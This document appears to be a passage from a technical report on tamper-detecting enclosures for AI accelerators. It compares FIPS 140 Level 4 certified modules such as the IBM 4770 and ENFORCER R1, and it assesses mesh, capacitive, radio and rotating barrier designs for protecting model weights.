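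Vendors can exclude components from the validation, even ones inside the enclosure, if they show that these do not affect the module's security. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), a Level 4 certificate for the ENFORCER R1, refers to excluded components, which include the general-purpose computer inside the enclosure. A vendor of AI hardware could similarly validate a small security processor and exclude the accelerator next to it.

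Level 4 testing also wouldn't normally cover the erasure of model weights. FIPS 140 requires the module to erase its critical security parameters (CSPs), such as keys, but weights would count as user data unless the vendor declared them to be CSPs. The laboratory would check that the keys were erased, but it would have no reason to check whether the controller had cleared the HBM. FIPS 140 also doesn't require a module to disable itself after an attack. A buyer who needs the enclosure to clear the weights or disable the accelerator has to specify that separately and pay for the test.

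A claim of "FIPS 140-3 validation" can also refer to a part with no physical protection. On 23 November 2026, Nvidia obtained a certificate for a cryptographic module in Vera, the host processor of its Vera Rubin systems. atsec lists the module at Level 1, which requires no physical barrier beyond production-grade components. AMD's cryptographic coprocessor for its Turin server processors is also at Level 1.

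NIST warns that the validation program does not assess a module's supply chain, so the certificate offers no assurance against a backdoor added at the factory. The program also does not test reliability. An operator with 10,000 enclosed accelerators therefore needs separate evidence of how often false alarms will erase the keys.

### The Atalla module: one design, two levels

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) examines two HSMs that have Level 4 certificates but very different barriers. The IBM 4765 is fully wrapped in a mesh. The gaps between tracks on the mesh's finest layer are at most 0.3 mm, and the layout varies from card to card.

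HP's Atalla module is much simpler. Two covers clamp onto the circuit board, and prying them apart relieves the pressure on the board, which opens several electrical contacts. The mesh in the covers is a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide with 1 mm gaps, and its layout is the same in every unit. By the geometric rule that Immler and colleagues use, a drill would have to be about 3 mm wide to be certain to break a track in a single layer of this mesh.

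HP obtained certificates for this design at both Level 3 and Level 4. The mesh was equally coarse in both versions. The only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the Level 4 version had EFP, so it also erased its keys when the temperature left a permitted range.

The comparison shows that a module can go from Level 3 to Level 4 without a better barrier, and that the smallest hole a barrier is sure to detect can be several times larger in one Level 4 module than in another. The Atalla module may still be hard to defeat despite its coarse mesh, because a hole helps an attacker only if it leads to a key, and the laboratory may have found no way to exploit such a hole.

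Level 4 requires "a high probability" of detection but does not specify which tools the attacker has, how many units they can practise on or how long they can work. IBM and its laboratory had to settle these details with NIST for the 4758, and another vendor's discussions may have ended differently. The certificate does not record which attacks the laboratory tried.

### Schemes that score the attack

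Other schemes rate products by how much effort the best known attack takes. Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, calls this the attack potential. The laboratory looks for ways to defeat the product and gives each one points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the design it needs, and for how hard it is to get access to the product.

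Suppose one expert can defeat an enclosure in two months with specialized equipment, easy access and publicly available design information. Under version 3.1 of the general evaluation method, this attack scores 7 points for the time, 6 for the expertise, 4 for the equipment, 1 for the access and 0 for the design information, a total of 18. A product counts as resistant to an attacker of "moderate" potential only if any successful attack on it would score at least 20 points, so this enclosure would fail.

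Immler and colleagues explain that evaluators in such a scheme rate the whole sequence up to successful exploitation, so making a hole does not count as an attack by itself. Some attack will always be possible, so the result depends on the effort required. For a well-designed module, they expect an attacker to need either several holes of 0.3 mm or one of 3 to 6 mm, wide enough to open up a chip's package. The Atalla mesh would be certain to detect a single hole only if it were about 3 mm wide or more.

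The payment card industry also scores attacks in points when it evaluates HSMs and payment terminals, with one score for devising an attack and another for carrying it out. Separate scores are useful for AI hardware, where an attacker may have to repeat the attack on thousands of enclosures. The industry's test rules for terminals also give a figure of 6 mil (about 0.15 mm) for the width and separation of the mesh tracks, and the Atalla tracks are more than six times as wide.

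A score depends on the attacks that the laboratory thought of, and a new technique can make an old score worthless. The scale also tops out well below the effort a determined state could make. Under the same Common Criteria method, more than six months of work adds 19 points and an expert adds 6, which together make the 25 points needed for the top grade. An enclosure that kept one expert busy for seven months could therefore get the best possible result, whereas the draft SL5 standard plans for 1,000 experts.

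Even so, a score is more useful than a FIPS 140 level to the designer of an accelerator enclosure. A sensible specification would set the Level 4 requirements as a minimum and also require hiring a laboratory to attack sample units and report the time, people, equipment and number of ruined units that its best attack took.

### Checklist for a certificate and its security policy

1. Look up the certificate number in NIST's database. An active certificate normally lasts five years, but an interim one lasts only two. If the status is historical, find out why. If it is revoked, disregard the certificate.

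2. Ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number. NIST recommends that the letter state whether the product is a validated module or contains one, and confirm that this module provides all of the product's cryptographic services.

3. Compare the part number and firmware version of the unit on offer with the entry. Ask how soon after each firmware update the vendor gets the certificate updated, and whether security fixes will have to wait.

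4. Read the caveat. The IBM 4770's certificate holds only "when operated in FIPS mode", and the ENFORCER R1's only when operators use a trusted path that the security policy defines.

5. Check the level for physical security as well as the overall level. In the template for FIPS 140-3 policies, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, the levels are in section 1.2. Look for areas marked "N/A". Both IBM certificates have that entry for "mitigation of other attacks".

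6. Check the module type. If it is single-chip, find out whether the chip has any tamper response or only a hard coating.

7. Find the drawing of the cryptographic boundary and the list of excluded components. Mark where the accelerator, its HBM, the host processor and the network links are. Anything outside the boundary or on the list needs separate evidence.

8. Go through the list of CSPs and look for the model weights, or at least the keys that encrypt them. For each secret, note where the module stores it, what erases it and whether the erasure still works when the unit has no outside power.

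9. Note the temperature and voltage limits, and compare them with conditions during shipping, storage and operation. For a FIPS 140-2 module, check whether it has EFP circuits or only passed the environmental tests.

10. Disregard the product description in the entry. The vendor wrote it, and NIST has not checked it.

11. Ask to see the laboratory's physical test report under a confidentiality agreement. It should show which tools the testers used, what size of hole they tried to make, how many units they had and how long they spent. If the vendor refuses, commission a separate attack on sample units before relying on the enclosure against anyone well resourced.

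## What the certified products contain

Few products have reached Level 4, and two of them contain most of what a designer of AI hardware could borrow. IBM seals a small computer on a plug-in card inside a tamper-detecting envelope. The card does its normal work while certified, but it is tiny by the standards of AI hardware. Private Machines, a Brooklyn company, built a much roomier tamper-detecting box that fits an ordinary server motherboard, but its certificate holds only while the computer inside stays off.

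### IBM's cards

IBM has been developing the same basic design since the 4758 in 1997. The 4765, 4767, 4768 and 4769 followed. The current model is the 4770, which IBM calls its latest generation, and no successor appears to be on sale. NIST's records list both the 4768 (NIST's *Certificate #3410*) and the 4769 (sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*) at Level 4 overall, so IBM has kept the level through several changes of hardware.

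According to IBM's data sheet, last updated in June 2023, the 4770 is a half-height, half-length card for a PCIe slot, the standard slot for expansion cards in a server. A card of that format measures roughly 17 by 7 centimeters. The 4770 draws at most 23.44 watts, while a single Nvidia B200 gives off about 50 times as much heat. The card needs air to flow over its sealed module at 300 feet per minute, or about 1.5 meters per second.

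The gap in data rate is even wider. The data sheet specifies four lanes of PCIe version 1.1, which can carry about 1 gigabyte per second in each direction. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek V3 would take more than 11 minutes to transfer over this connection. Counting both directions, NVLink on an H100 carries about 450 times as much data per second.

Most of the work on the card happens in a chip that IBM designed, which has general-purpose processors and dedicated circuits for encryption. Two pairs of processors run the same instructions in lockstep, and the hardware compares their results every clock cycle. IBM presents this as a reliability feature, but it would probably also catch some faults that an attacker induces with a voltage spike. Duplicating an accelerator's arithmetic would halve its useful output, so a designer would probably copy the idea only for the security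 processor.

IBM's security policy describes two circuit boards, one holding the batteries and the other carrying the sealed module. Battery power enters the module through a separate port, so staff can change the batteries without opening the envelope.

The firmware has four layers. The lowest is startup code that nobody can modify in practice, and it checks the layer above before handing over control. Further layers hold a special-purpose version of Linux and the application that handles keys. IBM also lets customers commission custom functions that run inside the sealed module. In principle, such a function could check licences for nearby accelerators or sign reports about their use, but a card with a custom function would need its own validation.

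A buyer could install a 4770 next to accelerators today. IBM's *How to Order* lists it for suitable x64 servers (Intel- or AMD-type processors) as well as IBM mainframes and Power systems. The card would protect the key that encrypts a model's stored weights. But once it released that key so an accelerator could load the model, the weights would be as exposed as they are now, because the envelope covers only the sealed module.

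### What makes a 4770 erase its keys

IBM divides alarms into two classes. A soft tamper event holds the module in reset for as long as the condition lasts and leaves the secrets intact. A hard tamper event erases the secrets and disables the module for good. The policy gives these thresholds:

| Condition | Soft tamper: reset | Hard tamper: erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C (±2 °C) | Below −38 °C (±3 °C) |
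| High temperature | Above 83 °C (±2 °C) | Above 90 °C (±2 °C) |
| Rapid temperature change | None listed | Yes, but with no published figure |
| Low battery | None listed | Below 2.4 V (±0.1 V) |
| Low voltage on the 5 V supply | Below 4.76 V | None listed |
| High voltage on the 5 V supply | Above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| High voltage on the 3.3 V supply or the battery | None listed | Above 4.2 V (±0.2 V) |
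| Penetration of the envelope | None listed | Yes |

In a hard tamper event, the tamper controller takes less than a millisecond to clear the battery-backed memory that holds the most important keys. This makes the encrypted keys in flash memory useless. The controller also clears the keys in the card's ordinary working memory.

The module then never starts again, because its startup code needs the erased secrets. IBM therefore does not have to burn out any components. Erasing secrets is enough to disable an HSM, but it would disable an accelerator only if the chip could not compute without the erased key.

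The soft class is probably the most useful part of the design for expensive hardware. If a server room overheats and the sensor reaches 85 °C, the card stops without being destroyed and recovers once it cools. As in the 4758, a drop in supply voltage only causes a reset. Only conditions that an attacker is likely to create, or that endanger the sensors, lead to erasure.

Cold during shipping can still destroy a card that no one has tampered with. The cold sensor's tolerance means it could trip at −35 °C, and IBM allows shipping at temperatures down to −34 °C, so the margin may be as small as one degree. The permitted storage range is narrower, from 1 to 60 °C. IBM ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs. Packing one small card this way is easy, but a server tray full of accelerators would need a much larger box and perhaps a heated truck.

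A flat battery also counts as a hard tamper event, since a controller without power can't detect an intrusion. IBM's policy is for operators to check for the low-battery warning as often as possible and to replace the battery as soon as the warning appears. In a data center with 10,000 enclosed accelerators, this becomes a permanent maintenance job, and spare units in a warehouse need the same checks and replacements as units in service.

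An accelerator would need different temperature thresholds. Its processor can get close to 83 °C under heavy load, so a sensor near it might keep resetting a healthy machine. The limit on the rate of temperature change would probably cause trouble too, because an accelerator heats up quickly when a job starts and cools quickly when it stops, whereas the load on an HSM rarely exceeds a couple of dozen watts. The designer would have to measure how fast temperatures change in normal operation and set the limit above that, but below the rate an attacker would cause with freezing spray.

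The laboratory tested the hardness of the 4770's barrier at −42 °C and 93 °C, just beyond the temperatures by which its sensors must trip. An attacker who heats the package to soften it should therefore trigger the erasure first. If the upper limit were raised to 110 °C for an accelerator enclosure, the barrier would have to stay hard slightly above that temperature.

IBM recommends that operators check which type of tamper event the module reports after an alarm and compare it with other logs. This helps them distinguish a dead battery from an attempt to drill into the module, but it doesn't restore the card to service.

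### The ENFORCER R1, a server in a sensing box

Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is the closest existing product to an enclosed AI server. NIST validated it at Level 4 in May 2021, after Penumbra Security tested it. Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) describes two metal boxes, one inside the other. A tamper-sensitive membrane surrounds the entire inner box, and the outer box marks the cryptographic boundary.

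A security chip, Maxim's MAX32550, monitors the membrane by constantly sending a random signal across it and checking what comes back. A break changes the returning signal, and the chip then erases every key it holds. Because the signal is random, an attacker can't feed a recorded copy of it into the chip while cutting through the membrane. The chip also senses temperature and voltage, and a shield in its own silicon triggers the same erasure if someone penetrates it. An external battery keeps the chip powered.

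The inner box can hold any one of 33 listed motherboards, all compact server boards with Supermicro model numbers. The policy also allows up to 256 gigabytes of memory and five drives. None of the permitted components is an accelerator. Private Machines needed only four versions of the inner box to fit all the boards, which suggests that the membrane and the security chip do not depend much on the computer inside. The hardware specification gives no dimensions or power rating, but boards of this class usually have processors rated at 100 watts or less, a small fraction of a B200's heat output.

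All of the module's connections run through two ribbon cables, which carry power, battery voltage, serial links, a few control signals and the signals for the status lights. Authorized users send commands to the security chip over a serial port, using the same type of encryption that protects websites. The policy lists no network port. Like the flat cable in IBM's 4758, ribbon cables are thin enough to pass through the wall with little disturbance, but NVLink or a coolant pipe could not run through such an opening.

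The R1 also protects against attackers who never cut into it. The grounded inner box blocks radio emissions, and filters smooth the power supply so that an observer can't infer the computer's activity from its power use. Private Machines says the observable signal is 100 to 350 decibels below the true power draw. The upper figure is far beyond what any instrument could measure, so it was presumably calculated from how the filter should behave. A filter for several accelerators would have to carry much larger currents, and the designer should ask for measurements under load.

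### Why the computer has to stay off

The R1's policy excludes the motherboard, memory and drives from the validation. Excluding components is common, but Private Machines adds the unusual condition that the computer must stay off. If it is ever switched on, that unit permanently loses its certification.

The R1 enforces this with a one-way marker called the "lost cert ratchet". When someone starts the computer, the module sets the marker, turns its status light blue and erases all but three of its secrets. The security chip's services stay available, but the module can never return to its certified state.

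As certified, the R1 is therefore an HSM. It creates, stores and uses keys on the MAX32550, and external users reach it over a serial port. The server inside, which is what makes the R1 interesting for AI, is idle.

Judging by the policy, Private Machines probably kept the server off to avoid having to address the standard's requirements for the operating environment. It could mark these requirements "not applicable" because the factory loads the security chip's firmware and nobody can change it after shipping. A running server with an ordinary operating system would be a modifiable environment of the kind they cover, so Private Machines would have had to show either that the server met them or that it could not affect the security chip however it behaved.

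An operator who doesn't need a certificate can still switch the computer on. The membrane is the same one the laboratory tested, and it presumably still protects the box. But the validation covers the box only with the computer switched off, so it doesn't show how the sensors behave around a hot computer or what would happen to data in the computer's memory after an alarm. The security chip erases the keys it stores itself, but up to 256 gigabytes of working memory are elsewhere in the box.

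Marketing material blurs this distinction. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* calls the ENFORCER SRX1 a Level 4 certified server and says that it can run Vault, HashiCorp's program for managing passwords and keys, "within a FIPS Level 4 certified environment". *Private Machines ENFORCER*, from the industry directory CyberSecTools, says the SRX1 holds several R1 blades, each of which is both a "compute engine" and an HSM. Under Private Machines' policy, an R1 loses its certificate if Vault runs on the R1's own motherboard, but not if Vault runs elsewhere and uses the R1 only to store its keys.

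Buyers of enclosed AI servers should expect the same ambiguity. A seller could truthfully say that an enclosure has a Level 4 certificate even if the certificate no longer applies once the first training job starts.

### What is known about the ENFORCER R2

Private Machines' next model might remove the restriction. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc* says that the ENFORCER R2 was "engineered to meet" Level 4 of FIPS 140-3 and runs standard operating systems and applications inside its tamper boundary. The same entry mentions CipherRack, which may be a version for a whole rack. The directory probably relies on the vendor's own descriptions, and a module can be "engineered to meet" Level 4 without ever being certified.

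The R2's progress towards validation is unclear, and no certificate, security policy or technical specification for it appears to be public. Its volume, power and data rate are therefore unknown. Most importantly, it is also unknown whether its computer may run while the module remains certified.

A prospective buyer should put that question to Private Machines in writing and ask for the draft security policy. If the R2's policy again excludes the computer, the buyer should look for a rule like the R1's ratchet. If the computer may run, the buyer should ask how hot it was during the physical tests. A certificate that covered a running server would be a valuable precedent for AI hardware because it would show that a laboratory and NIST can accept an ordinary computer running inside a Level 4 enclosure.

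### Other Level 4 modules

The remaining Level 4 modules add less, because they are also built to protect keys. The Keyper, from Ultra Electronics' AEP business, is probably the best known. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, used it to guard the key that secures the top of the domain name system. HP's Atalla module, which has a coarse mesh, is another of these modules. Utimaco is still waiting for a Level 4 certificate for its CSe. Its Se-Series has reached Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. A buyer who needs an active certificate now may have to settle for a Level 3 product like this one.

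New certificates take a long time even for experienced vendors. One version of the IBM 4770 joined the list of modules in testing on 14 January 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). NIST was still reviewing it at the end of November 2026, more than 22 months later, although the hardware had already passed at Level 4 under the previous standard. An enclosure for accelerators would raise questions that no laboratory has had to answer for an HSM, so its designer should probably allow at least two years for certification.

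### The products compared with AI hardware

The table sets the two documented products beside the AI hardware described earlier. The R2 is missing because it has no public specification.

| Property | IBM 4770 | ENFORCER R1 | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected volume | Under about 0.25 liters, estimated from the card format | One compact server board, up to four memory modules and five drives; no dimensions given | One accelerator, or an NVL72 tray with four accelerators and two host processors |
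| Power | 23.44 W at most | No figure given; the computer is off in the certified state | Up to 1,200 W for one B200 |
| Data rate | About 1 GB/s in each direction | Serial port only in the certified state; no rate given | 900 GB/s over NVLink for one H100 |
| Temperature range | 5 to 40 °C around the card in operation, −34 to 60 °C in shipping | Sensors for both extremes; no thresholds given | Hot spots that may exceed the 4770's reset threshold |
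| Response | Reset for moderate deviations; erasure and permanent disablement for severe ones or penetration | Erasure of all keys; the manufacturer will not reinitialize the module | Must also clear HBM to protect weights, and disable the accelerator to enforce limits |
| Certified scope | The working card with the listed firmware; FIPS 140-2 Level 4, now historical | The enclosure and security chip with the computer off; FIPS 140-2 Level 4, now historical | No Level 4 certificate for an enclosed accelerator appears to exist |

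The R1's separation of security from computing would transfer best to AI hardware. A small security chip with its own battery monitors the enclosure wall and stores the keys, without help from the computer inside. A designer could keep that arrangement and replace the motherboard with accelerators, without any changes to Nvidia's or AMD's chips. The security chip would also need a way to cut the accelerators' power and ensure the HBM is cleared, which neither product has had to do.

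IBM's two classes of alarm, reset and erasure, also apply to AI hardware, and the distinction matters more as the contents become more valuable. After any tampering, Private Machines won't reinitialize a module, and it warns operators not to trust what a tampered security chip reports about the cause. That policy is prudent for an enclosure that holds keys, but when the contents are accelerators, the designer should assign as many innocent conditions as possible to the reset class and reserve erasure for those that could hide an attack.

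The barrier itself is only partly reusable for AI hardware. Both products send their signals through thin cables, and neither barrier has been shown in certified use to work around anything as hot as an accelerator. The certificates are therefore good evidence for the sensing and erasure designs, but they provide almost no evidence that the barrier would work with coolant pipes or fast links.

The designer should settle the scope of the certificate before choosing the hardware. The designer can exclude the accelerators from the validation, as Private Machines did with its motherboard, but only after the laboratory and NIST have agreed that the excluded accelerators may run. If they don't agree, and no law requires a certificate, the money would be better spent on having a laboratory attack the enclosure while the accelerators inside run at full load.

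## Choosing the barrier and the sensors

The security chips in IBM's and Private Machines' modules would be easier to adapt to AI hardware than the barriers around them, so the designer of an accelerator enclosure has to choose a barrier almost from scratch. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the Level 4 products' defences, which they attribute to the industry's habit of relying partly on secrecy. The best evidence comes from researchers who have taken commercial modules apart or built their own barriers.

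Only the resistive mesh has a long commercial record. The main alternatives measure capacitance, fill the enclosure with radio waves, or spin the mesh around its contents. The public evidence for all of these alternatives comes from prototypes.

### The resistive mesh

In a resistive mesh, each track runs tightly back and forth, so a single conductor many meters long can cover a large area. The tamper controller passes a small current through the track and checks its resistance. A cut stops the current, a short circuit between neighbouring stretches lowers the resistance, and a partial cut raises it.

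The IBM 4765 has an envelope of this kind, made by the materials company W. L. Gore. Immler and colleagues took a piece apart and found four layers. Two have diagonal tracks about as wide as the gaps between them, which leaves small openings where a drill would go undetected. Gore closed these openings with two more layers, whose zigzag tracks are wider than the gaps between them. The tracks on one zigzag layer run exactly along the gaps in the other, so anything that comes straight through the sheet has to hit a track.

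The material matters as much as the pattern. Gore designed the layers to separate easily, and when the researchers peeled two of them apart, pieces of track stuck to the wrong side and the resistance changed. An attacker who lifts one layer to work on the next is therefore likely to set off the alarm. The tracks also break easily when touched, which makes them difficult to repair. IBM folds the sheet around the electronics and embeds it in opaque resin, as on the 4758, and the tracks show up poorly even on X-rays.

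The track layout varies from card to card, so an attacker who needs to open thousands of enclosures cannot reuse a map of one card's tracks.

A resistive mesh has to stay powered. Its controller cannot distinguish a track from an ordinary resistor of the same value, so an attacker with access to an unpowered mesh could measure a track and replace it with a matching resistor without being detected once power returns.

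Gore's envelope may no longer be on sale. Immler and colleagues described it in 2019 as formerly widespread but discontinued, and named no successor. IBM must have found a replacement or kept a supply, because its 2023 security policy for the 4770 still describes an envelope. No public source appears to say who makes it or how closely it resembles Gore's. Immler and colleagues also warned that such sheets need specialized manufacturing, which can force a buyer to depend on one supplier and trust it. Anyone planning an AI enclosure around a Gore-type mesh should find a manufacturer before designing anything else.

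### How small a hole the mesh can detect

A hole is certain to break a circuit only if it cuts right across at least one track. Suppose two layers of tracks of width *w* cover each other's gaps. Seen from above, the tracks then form side-by-side strips of width *w*. A hole of diameter 2*w* spans one complete strip wherever the attacker drills. A narrower hole can land on the border between two strips and cut only part of each.

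With tracks 0.15 mm wide, the smallest hole that the mesh reliably detects is 0.3 mm across. For a single layer with gaps as wide as its tracks, the limit rises to three track widths, because a drill can leave the near edge of one track intact, cross the gap and stop just short of the far edge of the next track. To detect every 0.3 mm hole, a single layer therefore needs tracks and gaps of 0.1 mm. Smaller holes are still risky for the attacker, because they may cut a track or narrow one enough for the controller to detect.

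Immler and colleagues consider 0.3 mm a reasonable limit because of the tools available. As a rule of thumb, a very thin drill bit can reach about 15 times its diameter, which is 4.5 mm for a 0.3 mm bit. Microprobe tips are about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, but the shaft behind the tip can be 0.5 mm thick. A designer can exploit these limits by keeping everything worth probing well below the mesh. An attacker would need a 0.5 mm drill to reach a depth of 7.5 mm. Immler and colleagues thought laser drilling impractical because it tends to leave cone-shaped holes, but they did not assess chemical solvents.

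The length of track needed grows with the area. A layer with 0.15 mm tracks and 0.15 mm gaps repeats every 0.3 mm, so one square meter needs 1 ÷ 0.0003 meters of track, or about 3.3 km. A module the size of IBM's card has a surface of about 0.03 m² and needs 100 meters per layer. A server case measuring 45 by 76 by 9 cm has a surface of about 0.9 m² and needs 3 km per layer, or 6 km for a pair of layers that together leave no gaps.

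The factory has to produce all of this track without a single break. Suppose a printing process leaves an average of one break per 2 km of track, in random places (the figure is invented). About 90% of gapless pairs for a card, which contain 200 meters of track each, would come out intact, but only about 5% of those for the server case would. The manufacturer could divide the large mesh into panels and discard the bad ones, but every join would then need its own protection.

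A large mesh is also harder to measure. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, consider an attacker who short-circuits a patch 5 mm square in a mesh 100 mm square, so that the current bypasses the patch and the attacker can cut it out. The track's resistance falls by only 0.25%. The controller needs at least 9 bits of precision to detect this, and the mesh's resistance must be stable as the temperature changes. If one track covered the whole server case, short-circuiting the same patch would change its resistance by about 0.003%. Keeping the change at 0.25% would take about 90 separately measured tracks.

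Even a 0.25% change in resistance is difficult to detect next to hot electronics. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh by one degree changes its resistance more than this attack would. The controller would have to compare neighbouring tracks at nearly the same temperature, or the manufacturer would have to use a material whose resistance varies less with temperature.

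### Covers that supply their own key

A mesh doesn't need a battery if it serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF). Immler and colleagues presented such an envelope, B-TREPID, in 2018. Drilling through it with a 0.3 mm bit changed its electrical properties and made the protected data unreadable. B-TREPID needed a custom manufacturing process, so the group next designed a pair of covers, one for the top of a circuit board and one for the bottom, that ordinary manufacturers of flexible circuit boards can produce.

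Each cover is about 0.24 mm thick. Inside it, 16 transmitting tracks cross 16 receiving tracks, each 0.1 mm wide with 0.1 mm gaps, between grounded copper shields. The crossings form 256 small capacitors that differ slightly because of random variations in manufacture. The measuring circuit sends opposite signals into two neighbouring transmitting tracks, which cancels the capacitance they have in common and leaves only the difference, at most about 0.3% of the capacitance itself. The circuit collects 128 of these differences, rounds them to fixed steps, corrects the remaining errors and derives a key.

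After serving as a PUF at start-up, the cover acts as an active tamper sensor while the device runs. The same circuit keeps checking the tracks for breaks and shorts and compares the capacitances with their start-up values. If anything changes too much, it erases the key.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 top covers, each 14 cm square. They estimated that one cover could supply about 665 bits of randomness under ideal conditions, while a strong key needs 256. They then drilled into several covers. A 0.3 mm hole always cut at least one transmitting and one receiving track, which the check for breaks would have detected immediately. They expected that, with that check switched off, a single hole would spoil at least 23 of the 128 values, leaving an attacker to guess about 80 bits.

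Repairs brought the attacker much closer. The researchers drilled a 5 mm hole, wide enough to hold an electromagnetic probe over a chip, and rejoined the four severed tracks with very thin copper wire. Eighteen values remained wrong, which left about 62 bits to guess. They no longer considered that infeasible. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values remained wrong. They had made the larger repair easier than it would be in practice, for example by rejoining the inner tracks before mounting the cover.

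A separate measurement of total capacitance still exposed both repairs. But that check helps only while the chip performing it works properly. An attacker who could read the raw measurements through the hole could ignore the alarm and try to reconstruct the key elsewhere.

The tests suggest that fine tracks cannot make up for a material that is easy to repair. The copper tracks in these covers are much finer than Gore's, but an attacker can reconnect them, whereas Gore's tracks fall apart. Immler and colleagues aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 and acknowledged that better materials would make repairs harder. X-rays did not help the attacker much, because the images showed the tracks through the copper shield but gave no useful information about the capacitances.

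The covers also held up reasonably well under changes in temperature and humidity. The researchers tested three of them with one measuring circuit between −20 and +60 °C, and wider rounding steps were enough to compensate for the drift. In a separate ageing test, they repeatedly held covers at 90 °C and 85% humidity, with drying at up to 110 °C in between. Most values returned to normal, and those that didn't were in the folded flaps, which the researchers had not fixed with resin. An accelerator enclosure would need similar tests with the key derived at high temperature, since parts of its wall could be hotter than 60 °C in service.

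A cover of this kind contains no key to steal when the power is off, so the device can sit in a warehouse for years without a battery. But the cover also can't respond to an intrusion while it is off, so a thief could take as long as needed to open the enclosure and remove a working accelerator. This may be acceptable if the goal is to protect encrypted weights, but usually not if the goal is to limit future use of the accelerator.

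Covering the server case would take about 46 covers of this size. Each cover's measuring circuit draws 0.6 watts, so together they would draw about 28 watts, which is negligible compared with the accelerators' power draw. The seams between cover and circuit board would be the harder problem, because the study left them for later work.

### Radio sensing

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure, so it doesn't need a continuous mesh. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits at 2 to 9 GHz, and the other picks up the signal after it has bounced off the walls and components. A needle, an open lid or an extra chip changes the reflections, so a controller compares the received signal with a reference that the manufacturer recorded while the case was intact.

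To test this, the researchers had a robot lower metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a 0.1 mm thick needle once it was 16 mm deep. They then spent ten days testing a working Dell server with a 1 mm thick needle lowered 40 mm deep, while the server's processors alternated between idling and running at full load. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

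Part of the improvement over earlier trials in the same server came from ignoring unreliable frequencies. Before the attacks began, the researchers recorded 300 measurements of the intact server under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. A manufacturer could do the same for every unit without attacking any of them.

The detection rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions, but components blocked most of the signal at about 50 of them, and the researchers left these out of the long test. More antennas might cover such positions.

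Areas near the walls are also hard to monitor. As a rough rule, sensitivity is poor within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, which is 1.5 cm at 5 GHz. In a case 4.4 cm high, the height of the slimmest standard rack servers, that would leave only the middle third fully sensitive. Higher frequencies would narrow this zone of poor sensitivity. Staat and colleagues also point out that an attacker might carry a very thin wire on a plastic needle, which could disturb the radio waves much less than solid metal, though they did not test this.

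A large practical advantage of radio sensing is that staff can open the case for a repair and record a new reference afterwards. It needs a battery whenever the server is unplugged, because the controller can't monitor the case without power. It is also slow. A full measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, whereas IBM's 4770 clears its most important keys in less than a millisecond once it detects an attack.

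### The rotating mesh

Götte and Scheuermann propose making a coarse mesh harder to attack by spinning it. In their inertial HSM, the computer stays still while a cage of ordinary circuit boards carrying mesh tracks rotates around it. An accelerometer on the cage measures the centrifugal acceleration, which is about 100 times the acceleration of gravity at 1,000 revolutions per minute and a radius of 10 cm. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, so even a cheap sensor can detect braking.

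The attacker then has to fool the accelerometer or work on the mesh as it moves. Nobody could survive turning with the mesh at 100 *g* for long enough to solder anything. A robot could turn with it, but to keep a tool over the same 5 mm patch for ten seconds, it would have to match the speed to within about 0.05 revolutions per minute. A pinhole would not be enough, because the computer stands still while the hole moves past it, so the attacker would have to disable the mesh and cut a larger opening. Götte and Scheuermann consider this infeasible, but they analyzed it only on paper, and nobody appears to have tried the attack.

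Their prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pis, hobbyist computers about the size of a bank card. It spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench, although it vibrated. Above 300 revolutions per minute, the accelerometer agreed with theory to within 0.5% after calibration.

False alarms from knocks should be rare. Severe earthquakes seldom shake the ground at more than 0.1 *g*, and a car's structure experiences about 10 *g* in a crash at 30 km/h, so the designer can set the alarm threshold well away from both. Worn bearings are a more likely cause of trouble, but the accelerometer could detect the extra vibration in time for staff to move the secrets to another unit.

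The rotating mesh can also have long gaps that let air through, because a track needs to sweep past each point on the computer only once per turn. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that an ordinary processor cooler inside the mesh could in theory remove 600 watts, compared with 30 watts through a 5 mm layer of thermally conductive epoxy in a sealed module. One Nvidia B200 gives off twice as much heat as that cooler could remove.

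The weakest point is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and an attacker might slip a tool in alongside it. Götte and Scheuermann suggest adding a second rotating disc inside the cage, though this adds moving parts. The motor also needs constant power. If it draws 10 watts, a large laptop battery would keep it turning for ten hours, and a two-day courier journey would take five to ten such batteries. Long storage would require a permanent power supply.

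The design is probably too large for standard server racks. To rotate around the long axis of the 45 by 76 by 9 cm server case, the cage would need to be at least 46 cm in diameter. The server would then take up more than ten units of rack height instead of the usual two, and the cage would probably be too wide for the rack.

### Light, temperature, voltage and radiation sensors

Every barrier needs other sensors behind it, because an attacker can also interfere with the memory or the monitoring circuit. The 4758 uses temperature, voltage and radiation sensors to detect such interference, and an accelerator enclosure would need all three.

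A light sensor can detect a new opening in the enclosure, and Immler and colleagues list one among the extra defences of the IBM module. In a server case, the designer would first have to deal with light from indicator lamps and any leaky optical connectors. A light sensor is an inexpensive addition to a mesh, but it is a poor substitute for one because an attacker can work in the dark.

Götte and Scheuermann also want the alarm circuit to detect or withstand laser light, vibration, gases and liquids. A liquid sensor could detect a solvent, but in a liquid-cooled server it would also detect coolant from a leaking hose. A leak should stop the machine without destroying it, so this sensor's alarm belongs in the reset class of IBM's scheme unless a second sensor also detects a problem.

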